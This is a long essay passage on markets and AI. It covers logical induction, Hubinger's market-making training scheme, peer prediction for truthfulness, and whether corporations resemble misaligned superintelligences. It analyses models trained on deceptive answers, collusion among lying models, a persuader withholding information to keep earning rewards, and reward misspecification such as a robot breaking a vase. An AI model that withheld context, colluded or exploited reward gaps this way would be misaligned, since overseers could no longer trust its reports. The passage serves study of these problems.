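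Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt, because it requires a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so the reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, based on the stock market, in *Logical Induction* (2016).

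### Beliefs as prices

In this theory, every mathematical sentence is a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Each day the reasoner posts prices, which serve as its beliefs, and has to trade at those prices with computer programs. Meanwhile, a slow, reliable process keeps producing proofs.

Suppose the reasoner leaves the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof arrives on day 10, when the trader has spent 5 dollars, the most it could have lost. After that, it pays 50 cents a day for a share worth a dollar, so its profit grows without limit. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient program can make unlimited profits trading against it while risking only a limited sum. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

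The same standard rules out inconsistent prices. Two sentences may both be impossible to prove or disprove, even though at least one of them must be true. If they trade at 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for 5 dollars. Once someone proves that at least one is true, the purchase is worth at least 10 dollars.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the standard. For any trader that responds gradually to prices, there are prices at which it does not trade. The program merges more and more traders into one large trader and each day looks for prices at which that trader does not trade. The gradual response is necessary because a sentence can refer to its own price. For example, a sentence might assert that its price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true and worth buying, and at 60 cents it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly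 from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, while one that gradually bought less as the price rose would reach a price at which it neither bought nor sold.

This standard implies that the prices settle down and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. It also implies that if a quick program can generate an endless series of true statements, the reasoner learns to price them near a dollar long before their proofs appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

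This is close to an exact version of Yudkowsky's idea of an efficient mind, because the prices contain no pattern of error that an efficient program can keep exploiting. But the guarantee covers only the long run and allows any finite number of mistakes, so a logical inductor could misprice "1 + 1 = 2" for a million years. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power and may take very long to become accurate. It also does not choose which questions to work on or which actions to take. The problem with refunded bets arises when somebody uses the prices to make decisions.

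### Goals without a single utility function

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, recalls in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) that he noticed a conflict between two familiar ideas. Economists say that nobody can reliably take money out of financial markets. The theorems behind the money pump seem to imply that a system nobody can exploit must be maximizing a utility function. A market should therefore have a utility function, and Wentworth wanted to know what it was.

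His 2019 essay "Why Subagents?" answered that it need not have one. A committee of two, for example, might own a pizza and swap it only if neither member objects. Ann prefers mushroom and blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, while Bob prefers anchovy and blocks the reverse. The committee would refuse either swap even if somebody added a few cents, so it does not regard the two pizzas as equally good. No scores for the pizzas can describe this behaviour, yet a dealer can't pump money out of the committee, because every swap it accepts leaves both members at least as well off.

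A market resembles this committee because people trade only when both sides expect to gain. The outcome depends partly on who owned what at the start, so two markets with the same members can make different choices.

Omohundro expected advanced systems to remove their inconsistencies until they pursued one measure as hard as they could, which is the standard picture of a dangerous machine. If Wentworth was right, a system can avoid exploitation without going that far, so an advanced system might have several goals and often leave things as they are. This is only mildly reassuring, because a system with several goals can still seek resources and resist being switched off, just as Ann and Bob disagree about toppings but would both vote for more money. Such a system protects people only if one of the goals with a veto includes their welfare.

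Wentworth later changed his mind. After a public debate with Yudkowsky, he continued the argument with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, and *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs their exchange. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth writes that Soares convinced him that a system with gaps in its preferences does follow a worse strategy than another it could have chosen.

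A committee can lose out when each member has a veto. Suppose Ann blocks a change on Monday that would cost her 1 point and give Bob 5, and Bob blocks a change on Tuesday that would cost him 1 point and give Ann 5. If they had agreed beforehand to let both changes through, each would be 4 points better off. A committee that makes every such bargain acts as if it maximized a weighted sum of its members' scores, which is a single utility function.

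The bargain depends on trust, because Bob could take his 5 points on Monday and still use his veto on Tuesday. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also argues that a system can keep gaps in its preferences and avoid sure losses if it never picks something worse than an option it has already turned down. So a system whose parts can make binding deals does face pressure towards a single goal, but the pressure is weaker than the money pump alone suggests.

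### A market in arguments

Neither theory gives a way to train a machine. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a training method in *AI safety via market making* (2020). He wanted a machine that would tell people what they would conclude about a question after hearing every relevant argument.

His method trains two models together. Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe. The first model, the predictor, forecasts how sure a human judge will be after reading all the arguments, and starts at 70 percent. The second, the persuader, looks for the argument that will move this forecast furthest, and finds one about high winds. The predictor lowers its forecast to 40 percent. The persuader's next argument is that the design includes dampers, and the forecast rises to 85 percent. They continue until new arguments from the persuader no longer change the forecast. The judge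 then reads all the arguments and is, say, 80 percent sure.

At every step, the predictor receives a penalty based on how far its forecast was from the judge's final figure of 80 percent. The persuader receives a reward based on how far its argument moved the forecast. After enough questions, the predictor should learn to forecast 80 percent immediately, because it can anticipate the whole exchange. The developers then keep the predictor and discard the persuader.

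Hubinger thought of the predictor as a market maker and the persuader as a trader who can influence the event being bet on. If the price is 70 cents and the trader can push the true chance down to 40 percent, a "no" share that costs 30 cents will be worth 60. Demski's arsonist profited the same way, but Hubinger's trader can influence the event only by changing a reader's mind. If the price doesn't move while such traders are looking for profits, it must already reflect everything they could say.

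The method needs a persuader that optimizes only for its next reward. Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind, and Christiano gave up on the idea because a liar who plans ahead would reveal the truth in tiny pieces and charge for each. Hubinger saw the requirement as an advantage because he expected it to be easier to check that a model does not plan ahead at all than to check how far ahead it plans.

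A forecast can also be stable but false, because some false arguments may convince people more than any correction. One reader suggested that the persuader might talk the judge out of reading the rest of the arguments. As a safeguard, Hubinger proposed letting the persuader question a saved copy of its earlier self and inspect the copy's workings. The persuader could then earn a reward by exposing its own lie, but he accepted that bad arguments might still convince the judge.

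Another reader doubted that training would settle down. Suppose 100 coins lie on a table, and the judge can look only at those the persuader reveals. The judge counts the heads among them and assumes that half of the others are heads. If the persuader always reveals every coin in the end, the predictor learns to announce the correct total immediately. The persuader then earns nothing, because nothing it reveals can change the forecast. A persuader that sometimes stayed silent would keep the predictor uncertain and earn more, but the predictor would no longer give the right answer. Hubinger replied that he did not intend the persuader to look far enough ahead to consider how its habits shape the predictor. When the reader asked how to train a persuader not to do this, Hubinger suggested several checks and said it was "still pretty unknown" whether they would work.

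In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried the procedure on existing language models. One copy of a model answered a question with a probability, and another copy argued against the answer for up to ten rounds. On five sets of questions about facts and ethics, the accuracy of models from the Qwen family rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. GPT and Llama models gained much less, and OpenAI's two open-weight models lost accuracy on four of the five sets.

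These modest results show that a second round of criticism often helps a middling model, but they leave Hubinger's main idea untested. Gho and colleagues gave the models instructions but did not train them, so the persuader received no reward for a successful argument. The experiment therefore can't show how a persuader would behave after millions of such rewards.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10 percent chance of happening. A seller knows a striking fact that would raise the buyer's estimate to 40 percent, and some context that would bring it back down to 20. If the buyer pays according to how useful the information seems after reading it, the seller earns more by sharing the striking fact alone, and so withholds the context.

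Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy is to let the buyer shop for information about the information before paying for it. A language model does the shopping, because it can read an offer and then forget it if it decides not to buy. They prove that a buyer who does not yet know what is on offer would choose this procedure over any other of the same general type. They also describe a version of Hubinger's scheme that handles more than yes-or-no questions, but call it "imperfect".

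### Payment without an answer key

A model can learn directly from a market if people already bet on the question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best available stand-in for true probabilities when it does not use outcomes. A model trained on prices would also learn their errors, such as the bias towards 50 cents that Le found in political markets.

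In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models bet play money on how well other models would do, so that the size of a bet would show confidence more clearly than a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure". The bets paid even odds, which weakens the signal, because a bettor who wants the highest average winnings should then stake everything whether they are 55 or 95 percent sure.

These bets also need someone who knows the right answers. Peer prediction, a branch of mechanism design, pays people for honest answers when nobody can check them, by comparing their reports with other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used it to train language models. Suppose models A and B answer the same question. A third model, the "expert", estimates how likely B was to give its answer, before and after reading A's answer. If the estimate rises from 20 to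 40 percent, A scores ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. If A's answer misleads the expert and the estimate falls from 20 to 10 percent, A scores about −0.69.

This rewards more than agreement, because a correct answer may help to predict a wrong one. A student who has solved a tricky problem, for example, can often guess which mistake a classmate will make. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs, none can gain by being the only one to lie. If their beliefs vary, this remains approximately true with enough participants and experts.

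In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. It worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly. In a separate test, direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over a hundredfold.

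A weak supervisor that can check a much stronger model would be very valuable, since people may soon be supervising models much stronger than themselves. But only one of the four models that supplied the training answers had instructions to deceive. The proofs also cover only models that lie alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. If most of the models told the same lie, an honest answer might be the one that failed to predict the rest.

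Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, designed a reward for several models that judge whether another model's answers are right. The reward is zero for empty agreement, such as when the judges always say "right". For each pair of judges, a two-by-two table counts how often both said "right", both said "wrong", or they disagreed in each direction. The table's score is its determinant, which is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. The reward is the product of the scores from two batches of questions.

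Suppose two judges agree on all four questions in each batch, calling two answers right and two wrong. Each table scores 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and the payment is 16. If one of them lazily calls everything right, both tables score zero. However, a judge that reverses every verdict gets −4 in each batch, and the payment is again 16, because the formula rewards information whether or not the judge is honest. Chen and colleagues allow for this exception in their proof, and they also assume that the judges start out close to honest and change only a little.

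With three judges of about 7 billion parameters each, the majority verdict was correct on 87 percent of a set of hard school science questions, compared with 78 percent for the best rival method. On a broad set of exam questions, it was correct on 71 percent, compared with 60. Part of the improvement came from weak judges catching up with a strong one, which had scored 83 and 63 percent on the two sets by itself. On graduate-level science questions, the majority scored only 22.5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Payments of this kind can draw out and combine information the models already contain, but they cannot add information that all of the models lack.

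### Ten traders with one opinion

Markets and peer prediction both work best when participants make different mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do. Ten copies of a small Llama model each received 100 dollars and traded through Hanson's market scoring rule on questions that play on common misconceptions. Trading did not measurably improve accuracy. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single copy working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

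The copies tended to be wrong about the same questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Under a standard formula, *N* forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. This gives 10/7.3, or about 1.4, for ten copies and still about 1.4 for a million.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Qiu and colleagues used the same kind of training to reward truthfulness, so repeated rounds might make models both more honest and more alike. The reward comes from comparing the models with each other, and greater similarity would weaken that comparison.

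Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to 0.40, but ten traders were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Larger models may have the same problem. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four leading models with a bookmaker over the tournament's 104 matches, and found that the models made similar predictions and could not beat the betting market.

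The market's one advantage was that it did better than debate when most of the copies had instructions to mislead. With nine such copies out of ten, the market was right 60 percent of the time, while a debate among the same copies was right 44 percent of the time. With only one, debate was right 74 percent of the time and the market 68 percent. A liar has to spend more and more money to keep pushing a market price, but can win over the others in a debate without spending any.

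### Human judges and competing machines

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wanted to use such competition to govern institutions. In his 2025 essay "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", he argued against putting one AI in charge of public decisions. Instead, people would write simple rules for a contest and decide what counts as winning, and anyone could enter an AI. Futarchy was one of his examples, with AIs doing much of the trading.

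Another was "distilled human judgment". Suppose a fund wants to divide its money among thousands of open-source software projects, which would take 10,000 comparisons such as "did this project contribute more than that one?" No jury has time for all of them, so each AI answers all 10,000 and a human jury answers 100 chosen at random. The fund relies on whichever AI, or mixture of AIs, agrees best with the jury. Since any comparison could be among the 100, each AI has to predict the jury's answers to all of them.

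This has a practical advantage over trusting one machine, because people can replace a bad entrant without changing the rules. Buterin's jury also keeps giving new judgments, so the contest does not depend on a formula written years earlier. But as with traders who bet on a judge's verdict, an AI gains nothing by being wiser than the jury. If jurors overrate famous projects, an AI that does the same will beat one that values the projects correctly. Competition corrects an entrant's mistakes only if the jury can recognize them and another entrant avoids them. Models with the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured would often all make the same mistake.

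## 2007 to 2024: are corporations already misaligned superintelligences?

Buterin hoped that people could keep control of competing machines by deciding what counts as winning. Companies already compete, with profit as the measure of winning, and many people doubt that anyone controls the competition. One of Yudkowsky's readers raised the comparison as early as 2007, asking him for good critiques of the idea that corporations are superintelligent, or at least more intelligent than any individual.

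A later commenter on LessWrong thought modern corporations looked remarkably like the unfriendly AI that Yudkowsky described, because they are powerful, potentially immortal, and sacrifice everything else people care about to one simple measure, shareholder value. The commenter doubted only their intelligence, which in practice might be closer to that of their stupidest manager. Another reader objected that a company has no single goal, because it is a group of people with many goals who often settle for good enough results or look after themselves at the shareholders' expense.

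*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a LessWrong post, extended the comparison by counting an organization's computers as part of the organization. The post reports a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute at the time. Muehlhauser said that an organization may be better than people at digging oil wells, but not at everything people do, such as composing music or proving theorems. He added that its members' brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. The post replies that an oil company does not need to compose music, and that a company can buy or rent a warehouse full of computers if it needs one. It adds that a company can also pay for AI research and so improve its own thinking.

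One commenter replied that organizations suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow. Another wrote, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Both can be right, because an organization of 100,000 people does not have to be 100,000 times as clever as one person to get its way.

People have drawn different conclusions from the comparison. Some say that worrying about machines distracts from the real danger, which is companies. Others say that machines will be no worse than companies, which humanity has survived and mostly benefited from. A few say that capitalists who fear AI are unconsciously projecting their own traits onto it. These claims need different evidence, and anyone who thinks companies are a grave danger can hardly find the comparison reassuring.

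### Companies as the real danger

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gave the boldest version in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He wrote that the singularity was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. By then technology had changed in ways nobody could have predicted, and people were living among "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing", by which he meant markets and bureaucracies.

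Hayek had admired the market for the same ability to process information that no single person could handle. Shalizi thought such systems treated people as disposable, including the people they are made of. He included government departments as well as private firms, and he described them as having a drive to expand but avoided saying they had a purpose, so his view does not depend on whether a company is really an agent. But if the great upheaval is in the past, humanity came through it, and most people now live longer and more comfortably than their ancestors did, so the same history can also be used to argue against worrying.

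In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anybody register a company for a fee instead of requiring a royal charter or an act of Parliament. A company may make electric cars, brew beer or sell life insurance, but it also has to bring in revenue, which Stross compared to breathing. It usually earns the money by doing its declared job, but sometimes it tries to change its surroundings so that the money comes in even if it doesn't do that job.

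His main example was the car. Cars suit spread-out suburbs, where buses and trams work badly, so car makers lobbied, and sometimes paid bribes, for laws and town layouts that favoured driving. Together with oil companies, road builders and insurers, they form a system in which accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year. Nobody in the industry wants those deaths, but most of their cost doesn't appear in its accounts.

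Regulation has made cars much safer. Brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, and seat belts were not yet standard in the 1950s. But Stross complained that regulators often come from the industry they regulate, because few other people understand it, and that they act too late. In 2011 the European Union required websites to warn visitors about cookies, small files used for tracking, but he thought the rule would have been useful in the mid-1990s. Uber had been expanding for eight years before Europe's top court ruled that it was a taxi service.

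This is good evidence that companies do serious harm and that governments are slow to stop them. It does not show that companies are more dangerous than AI. Stross dismissed AI for a separate reason. He called belief in a coming singularity a "warmed-over Christian heresy" and saw little sign that human-like, self-directed machines would arrive soon. That forecast now looks poor, since the models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested choose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts.

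One of his figures also counts against the comparison. A typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20, largely because companies acquire each other. A superintelligence with no rivals, like Alexander's Gardener, would face no such check.

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, thought the biggest technology companies were running out of rivals. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) pointed out that Google, Facebook and Amazon had avoided antitrust action because they did not raise prices for consumers, the traditional sign of a harmful monopoly. This is a Goodhart effect in the law, because high prices were a fair sign of monopoly until companies found ways to dominate a market while charging little or nothing. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained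 a monopoly in search, more than a decade after the government first investigated it.

### Fear of AI as projection

Chiang's essay also tried to explain why technologists fear AI. It begins with an example from Elon Musk, in which a machine built to pick strawberries ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because they already knew organizations that behaved the same way. The machine grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every start-up hopes to do.

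He argued that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as easily imagine a genie that solves everybody's problems, or a mathematician lost in abstract theorems. Silicon Valley, he said, had instead imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism". Boing Boing (2017) agreed and said that business leaders were projecting onto computers their fear of the companies they command only in name.

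Chiang had also found it odd that a machine clever enough to conquer the world never asks whether this is a good idea. Most adults can step back and question what they are doing, an ability he called insight. He then noticed that companies lack insight too, because capitalism does not reward the people in charge for using theirs.

Scott Alexander answered in 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that companies and superintelligences are both non-human optimizers and will be alike in some ways. Facebook "knows", through its employees, that people enjoy friendships away from the screen, but it has no incentive to act on this. A superintelligence could likewise understand human values and ignore them. On this point, Chiang's comparison supports the fear he wanted to dismiss, because if thousands of thoughtful employees can make up a company that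 never questions what it is doing, a highly intelligent machine could also fail to do so.

Alexander argued that a resemblance cannot refute anything. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that such plants can never exist. Resemblances are also easy to find. He joked that physicists imagined stars that suck in everything around them because superstar physicists draw money away from the humanities. As a psychiatrist, he was wary of diagnosing projection in people he did not know well. He described therapists who decide that a patient's fears about her husband are really about herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband abuses the children.

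He also disputed the history. Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley's tycoons took an interest, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did.

Another difficulty comes from Chiang's own essay, where he noted that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was complacent about AI. Chiang took this as evidence that the warnings were not a trick to distract the public. But if running a ruthless company makes people fear ruthless machines, Zuckerberg should have been among the most frightened. A proper test would compare many executives to see whether those with more ruthless companies fear AI more, but neither Chiang nor Boing Boing offered one.

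Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One, komponisto, read the essay as a warning that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* had read it much the same way. This argument can hold even if AI is dangerous too. Another reader, yodelyak, added that the two dangers are connected, because the most likely builders of a superintelligence are companies that put money first.

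Yodelyak's argument is stronger than the projection argument, since it works even if everybody's fears are reasonable. But komponisto's reading leaves out part of Chiang's essay. Chiang wrote that the doomsayers were probably sincere but that this did not make the threat real, and that people should worry about Google's hold on online business, not its AI laboratory.

Chiang later gave a more direct reason for doubting the threat, based on what machines can do rather than on the theory of projection. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an article in which Chiang examined the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion and found the idea less plausible the more closely he looked.

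### What companies cannot do

Yudkowsky answered on Arbital by asking which of the properties that would make a machine dangerous also apply to companies. He thought the answer depended on the task. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's, because thousands of people can work on different parts of it. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than hire the strongest player available. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat the rest of the world in a game played over the internet.

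Companies are also not efficient in Yudkowsky's sense, although a large company's share price may be. The price often falls after the company does something stupid, and outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one it is following. Markets of the kind Hanson proposed might improve a company's forecasts, but very few companies use them. Yudkowsky suspected that the markets' forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

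A company cannot redesign the human brains that do most of its thinking, and its attempts to improve itself often produce more bureaucracy. It also has to deal with other companies, governments and the public, all of whom think as fast as it does. The people who run it can go to prison, so an executive who had a rival murdered would take most of the risk while the shareholders got most of the benefit. Yudkowsky agreed that some companies had behaved like psychopaths, and named the tobacco industry, but even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips.

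He was calmer about companies because he thought they were weak, not that they were good. Most of the weaknesses he listed arise because companies are made up of people, so those weaknesses would not protect anyone from a firm staffed by AIs.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simulation to show how slowly a team's best idea improves as the team grows. Suppose each member suggests one idea, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the team always picks the best idea, its choice would average about 115 with ten people, 125 with a hundred, 132 with a thousand, and only about 164 with all eight billion people on Earth.

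Even this is too generous to companies, because people tend to have similar ideas, and someone has to recognize the best one. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that a commentator took for a mistake, and Miles credited that move with winning the game. If an employee had proposed the move, managers who shared the commentator's opinion would have rejected it.

Miles also distinguished between how much a company can do and how quickly it can react. A hard disk sent by post can move more data in a week than a slow telephone line, but none of it arrives until the parcel does. Similarly, thousands of employees can do a huge amount of work, but each decision still takes as long as people need to make it. Miles thought this was a big part of why governments can control companies. Stross's example of Uber suggests that governments only just manage to, since they also consist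 of people and are often slower than companies. They would lag much further behind a machine that could react in seconds.

### An argument that proves too much

In 2022 Katja Grace used companies to test the whole case for AI risk in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She summarized the case as saying that superhuman AIs will probably pursue goals, that most of the goals they might have would be disastrous for people, and that a number of such AIs could take control of the future.

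She then applied the same argument to corporations instead of AIs. Companies pursue goals because it is profitable. A goal such as maximizing revenue may be useful for a while but become harmful once the company has enough influence, and nobody knows how to specify a safe goal. Companies are also more capable than individuals, so they can be expected to gradually gain more power. These steps seem about as plausible for companies as for AIs, yet few people expect companies to end humanity. If the argument is wrong about companies, it may also be wrong about AI.

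Grace expected people to reply that companies are made of humans, or are not clever or coherent enough to take over. In that case, she wrote, the argument about AI needs to mention these conditions, so that it applies to AI and not to companies. Otherwise the future may look rather like the present, with large organizations pursuing goals that only partly match everyone else's and causing problems that people can mostly keep under control.

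In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) supplied some of the missing conditions. They argued that a company has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs only a small part of humanity and loses a lot of effort to poor coordination. They expected AI developers, by contrast, to keep building more capable systems until some of those systems could overpower everyone. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, replied that humans cannot combine into superintelligent companies, and that if they could, he would want somebody to give those companies the right values.

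Other readers were less sure that the answer about companies was wrong. One imagined someone warning five hundred years ago that corporations would destroy life on Earth, and thought the warning was coming true because companies are now leading the race to build AI. Another thought Grace should have looked at governments, which are far more powerful. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some companies might have done the same if governments had let them.

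The East India Company, a London trading firm without such limits, conquered much of India. By the early nineteenth century, its private army was larger than Britain's regular army. The British government took over its territories in 1858. Companies seem manageable today partly because states do not let them have armies.

Grace's objection succeeds against the three-step argument, which gives no reason why AI should be harder to control than a company. A fuller argument has to show that machines will think faster than the institutions around them, cooperate better than employees do, and keep becoming more capable. None of this follows from a bad goal, so each claim needs its own evidence. In 2024 AI Impacts still noted that an argument for AI risk "appears to apply to human groups such as corporations", and a reader responded with a link to Yudkowsky's comparison.

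### Where the fear came from

Some critics were more interested in explaining the believers than in comparing machines with companies. Chiang linked the imagined machine to Ayn Rand's libertarianism, in which ambitious people ask who can stop them rather than who will let them. Stross blamed science fiction, saying that rich tech founders had read 1980s cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

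Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in the San Francisco area, criticized transhumanists for years on his blog. He argued that they had turned religious hopes into technical ones, with superintelligence, very long lives and unlimited wealth in place of God's powers. He also saw a strong strain of market libertarianism in their politics. The Extropians, who made spontaneous order one of their principles, fit that description well.

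In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced a longer lineage. They used the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, the rationalism of LessWrong, and effective altruism, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Their criticism focused more on eugenics than on markets, arguing that these movements inherited the eugenicists' ambition to improve humanity and that this ambition drives the race to build general AI.

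The historical links are real, since many of the same people took part in several of these movements. But Gebru and Torres group people who welcome superintelligence with people who dread it, so a shared history cannot by itself explain why some of them became afraid. It may better explain why they agree that superintelligence is possible and would matter more than almost anything else.

A critic who claims that libertarian politics produced the fear of AI would have to show that libertarians fear AI more than equally informed people with different politics, and that the politics came first. The best-known individuals do not fit this pattern. Hanson and Caplan are among the keenest defenders of markets, and both were less worried than Yudkowsky. Alexander was very worried, but he wrote a long criticism of libertarianism. Libertarians were far more common in LessWrong's early surveys than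 in the general population, but liberals and socialists together outnumbered them. The surveys are evidence that the readership was unusual, but they cannot establish what caused its members' views on AI.

Libertarian habits might instead show up in what people proposed to do about the danger. Yudkowsky's institute originally planned to build a superintelligence itself, as a private project that would affect everyone, as Chiang's account would largely predict. But Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal in *Time* magazine was far from libertarian. He called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

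### The trouble with formal rules

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, challenged the same circle from within mechanism design. He had co-written *Radical Markets*, a 2018 book that proposed new kinds of auctions and voting. In his 2019 essay "Why I Am Not a Technocrat", he criticized people who want experts trained in formal methods to optimize society, and counted rationalists and effective altruists among them. He argued that a formal model always leaves out something important, and that the people who know what is missing often cannot speak the experts' language. He therefore wanted designers to explain their systems in ordinary words and learn from the public's objections.

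Weyl's account could explain why the same people were drawn to futarchy and to theories of superintelligence, since both treat the world as something to optimize. It explains less well why they feared superintelligence, because their warning about flawed measures was close to his own. To show that a technocratic outlook misled them, a critic would need cases in which they trusted a formal system despite outsiders' objections that later proved right. Futarchy would be one such case if somebody tried it and it failed because of the problem Cowen raised, the difficulty of separating values from beliefs.

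Alexander replied in "Contra Weyl on Technocracy" (2021). He thought Weyl's definition of technocracy grouped very different things together, and he pointed out that policies imposed from above include successes, such as the desegregation of American schools, as well as disasters. To judge whether formal methods work, it is better to compare a formal rule with whatever it replaced, because lists of successes or disasters cannot settle the question.

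Radio licences allow such a comparison. In the 1980s the American government gave out many mobile telephone licences by lottery, and one group of winners sold its Cape Cod licence to a telephone company for about $41 million. In 1994 the government began using auctions designed by economists, so the public received the money instead.

A later auction shows what a formal design can miss. In 2016 and 2017 the government paid television stations to give up frequencies that mobile companies could use. Investors had bought dozens of stations beforehand, and anyone who owned several could gain by keeping some out of the auction.

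Suppose, to simplify, that the government needs two of four stations and pays each seller the lowest offer it rejects. The stations are worth 10, 20, 30 and 60 million dollars to their owners. If each has a different owner, nobody can gain by lying, for the same reason as in Vickrey's auction, and the government buys the two cheapest for 30 million each. If one investor owns both of those, selling them brings a gain of 20 + 10 = 30 million. But if the investor offers only the cheapest, the government must also buy the station worth 30 million, and the lowest rejected offer rises to 60 million. The investor then gains 50 million on the station it sells and still owns the other, without breaking any rule.

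## 2019 to 2026: what changes when institutions run on AI

The investor in that auction exploited a gap in the rules. Employment contracts have gaps too, but most employees do not exploit every one they find, which is partly why people can tolerate companies whose formal goal is profit.

In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compared gaps in contracts with flaws in the goals people give to machines. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what to do in every situation. Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every situation, writing more terms costs money, and a court cannot enforce a term about something it cannot observe. An engineer who writes a reward function, the formula that scores a machine's behaviour in training, faces much the same difficulties.

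Suppose a robot earns a point for every box it carries across a room, and somebody leaves a vase in its path. The robot would carry two fewer boxes an hour if it went round the vase, and it loses no points for breaking it, so it breaks the vase. A human mover paid by the box would also earn less by going round, but nearly every mover would do so. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover knows what the customer wants and how a court would rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that human contracts work because law and custom supply the missing terms, and that researchers should build machines that can supply them too.

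Ignorance is now a smaller part of this problem, since a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can explain why a mover should avoid breaking the vase. We can be less sure that the model will act accordingly if its training rewarded it only for moving boxes.

Yudkowsky and Miles were calm about companies largely because companies are slow and made up of people who would object to anything monstrous. If AIs do the work, a company can become much faster, and its workers won't object unless someone designs them to. Begin and colleagues found that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so even a thousand AI employees might all miss the same problem.

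### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano told a two-part story of how this could go wrong. It was slower than the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious machine suddenly overpowers everyone. He thought that picture was probably mistaken.

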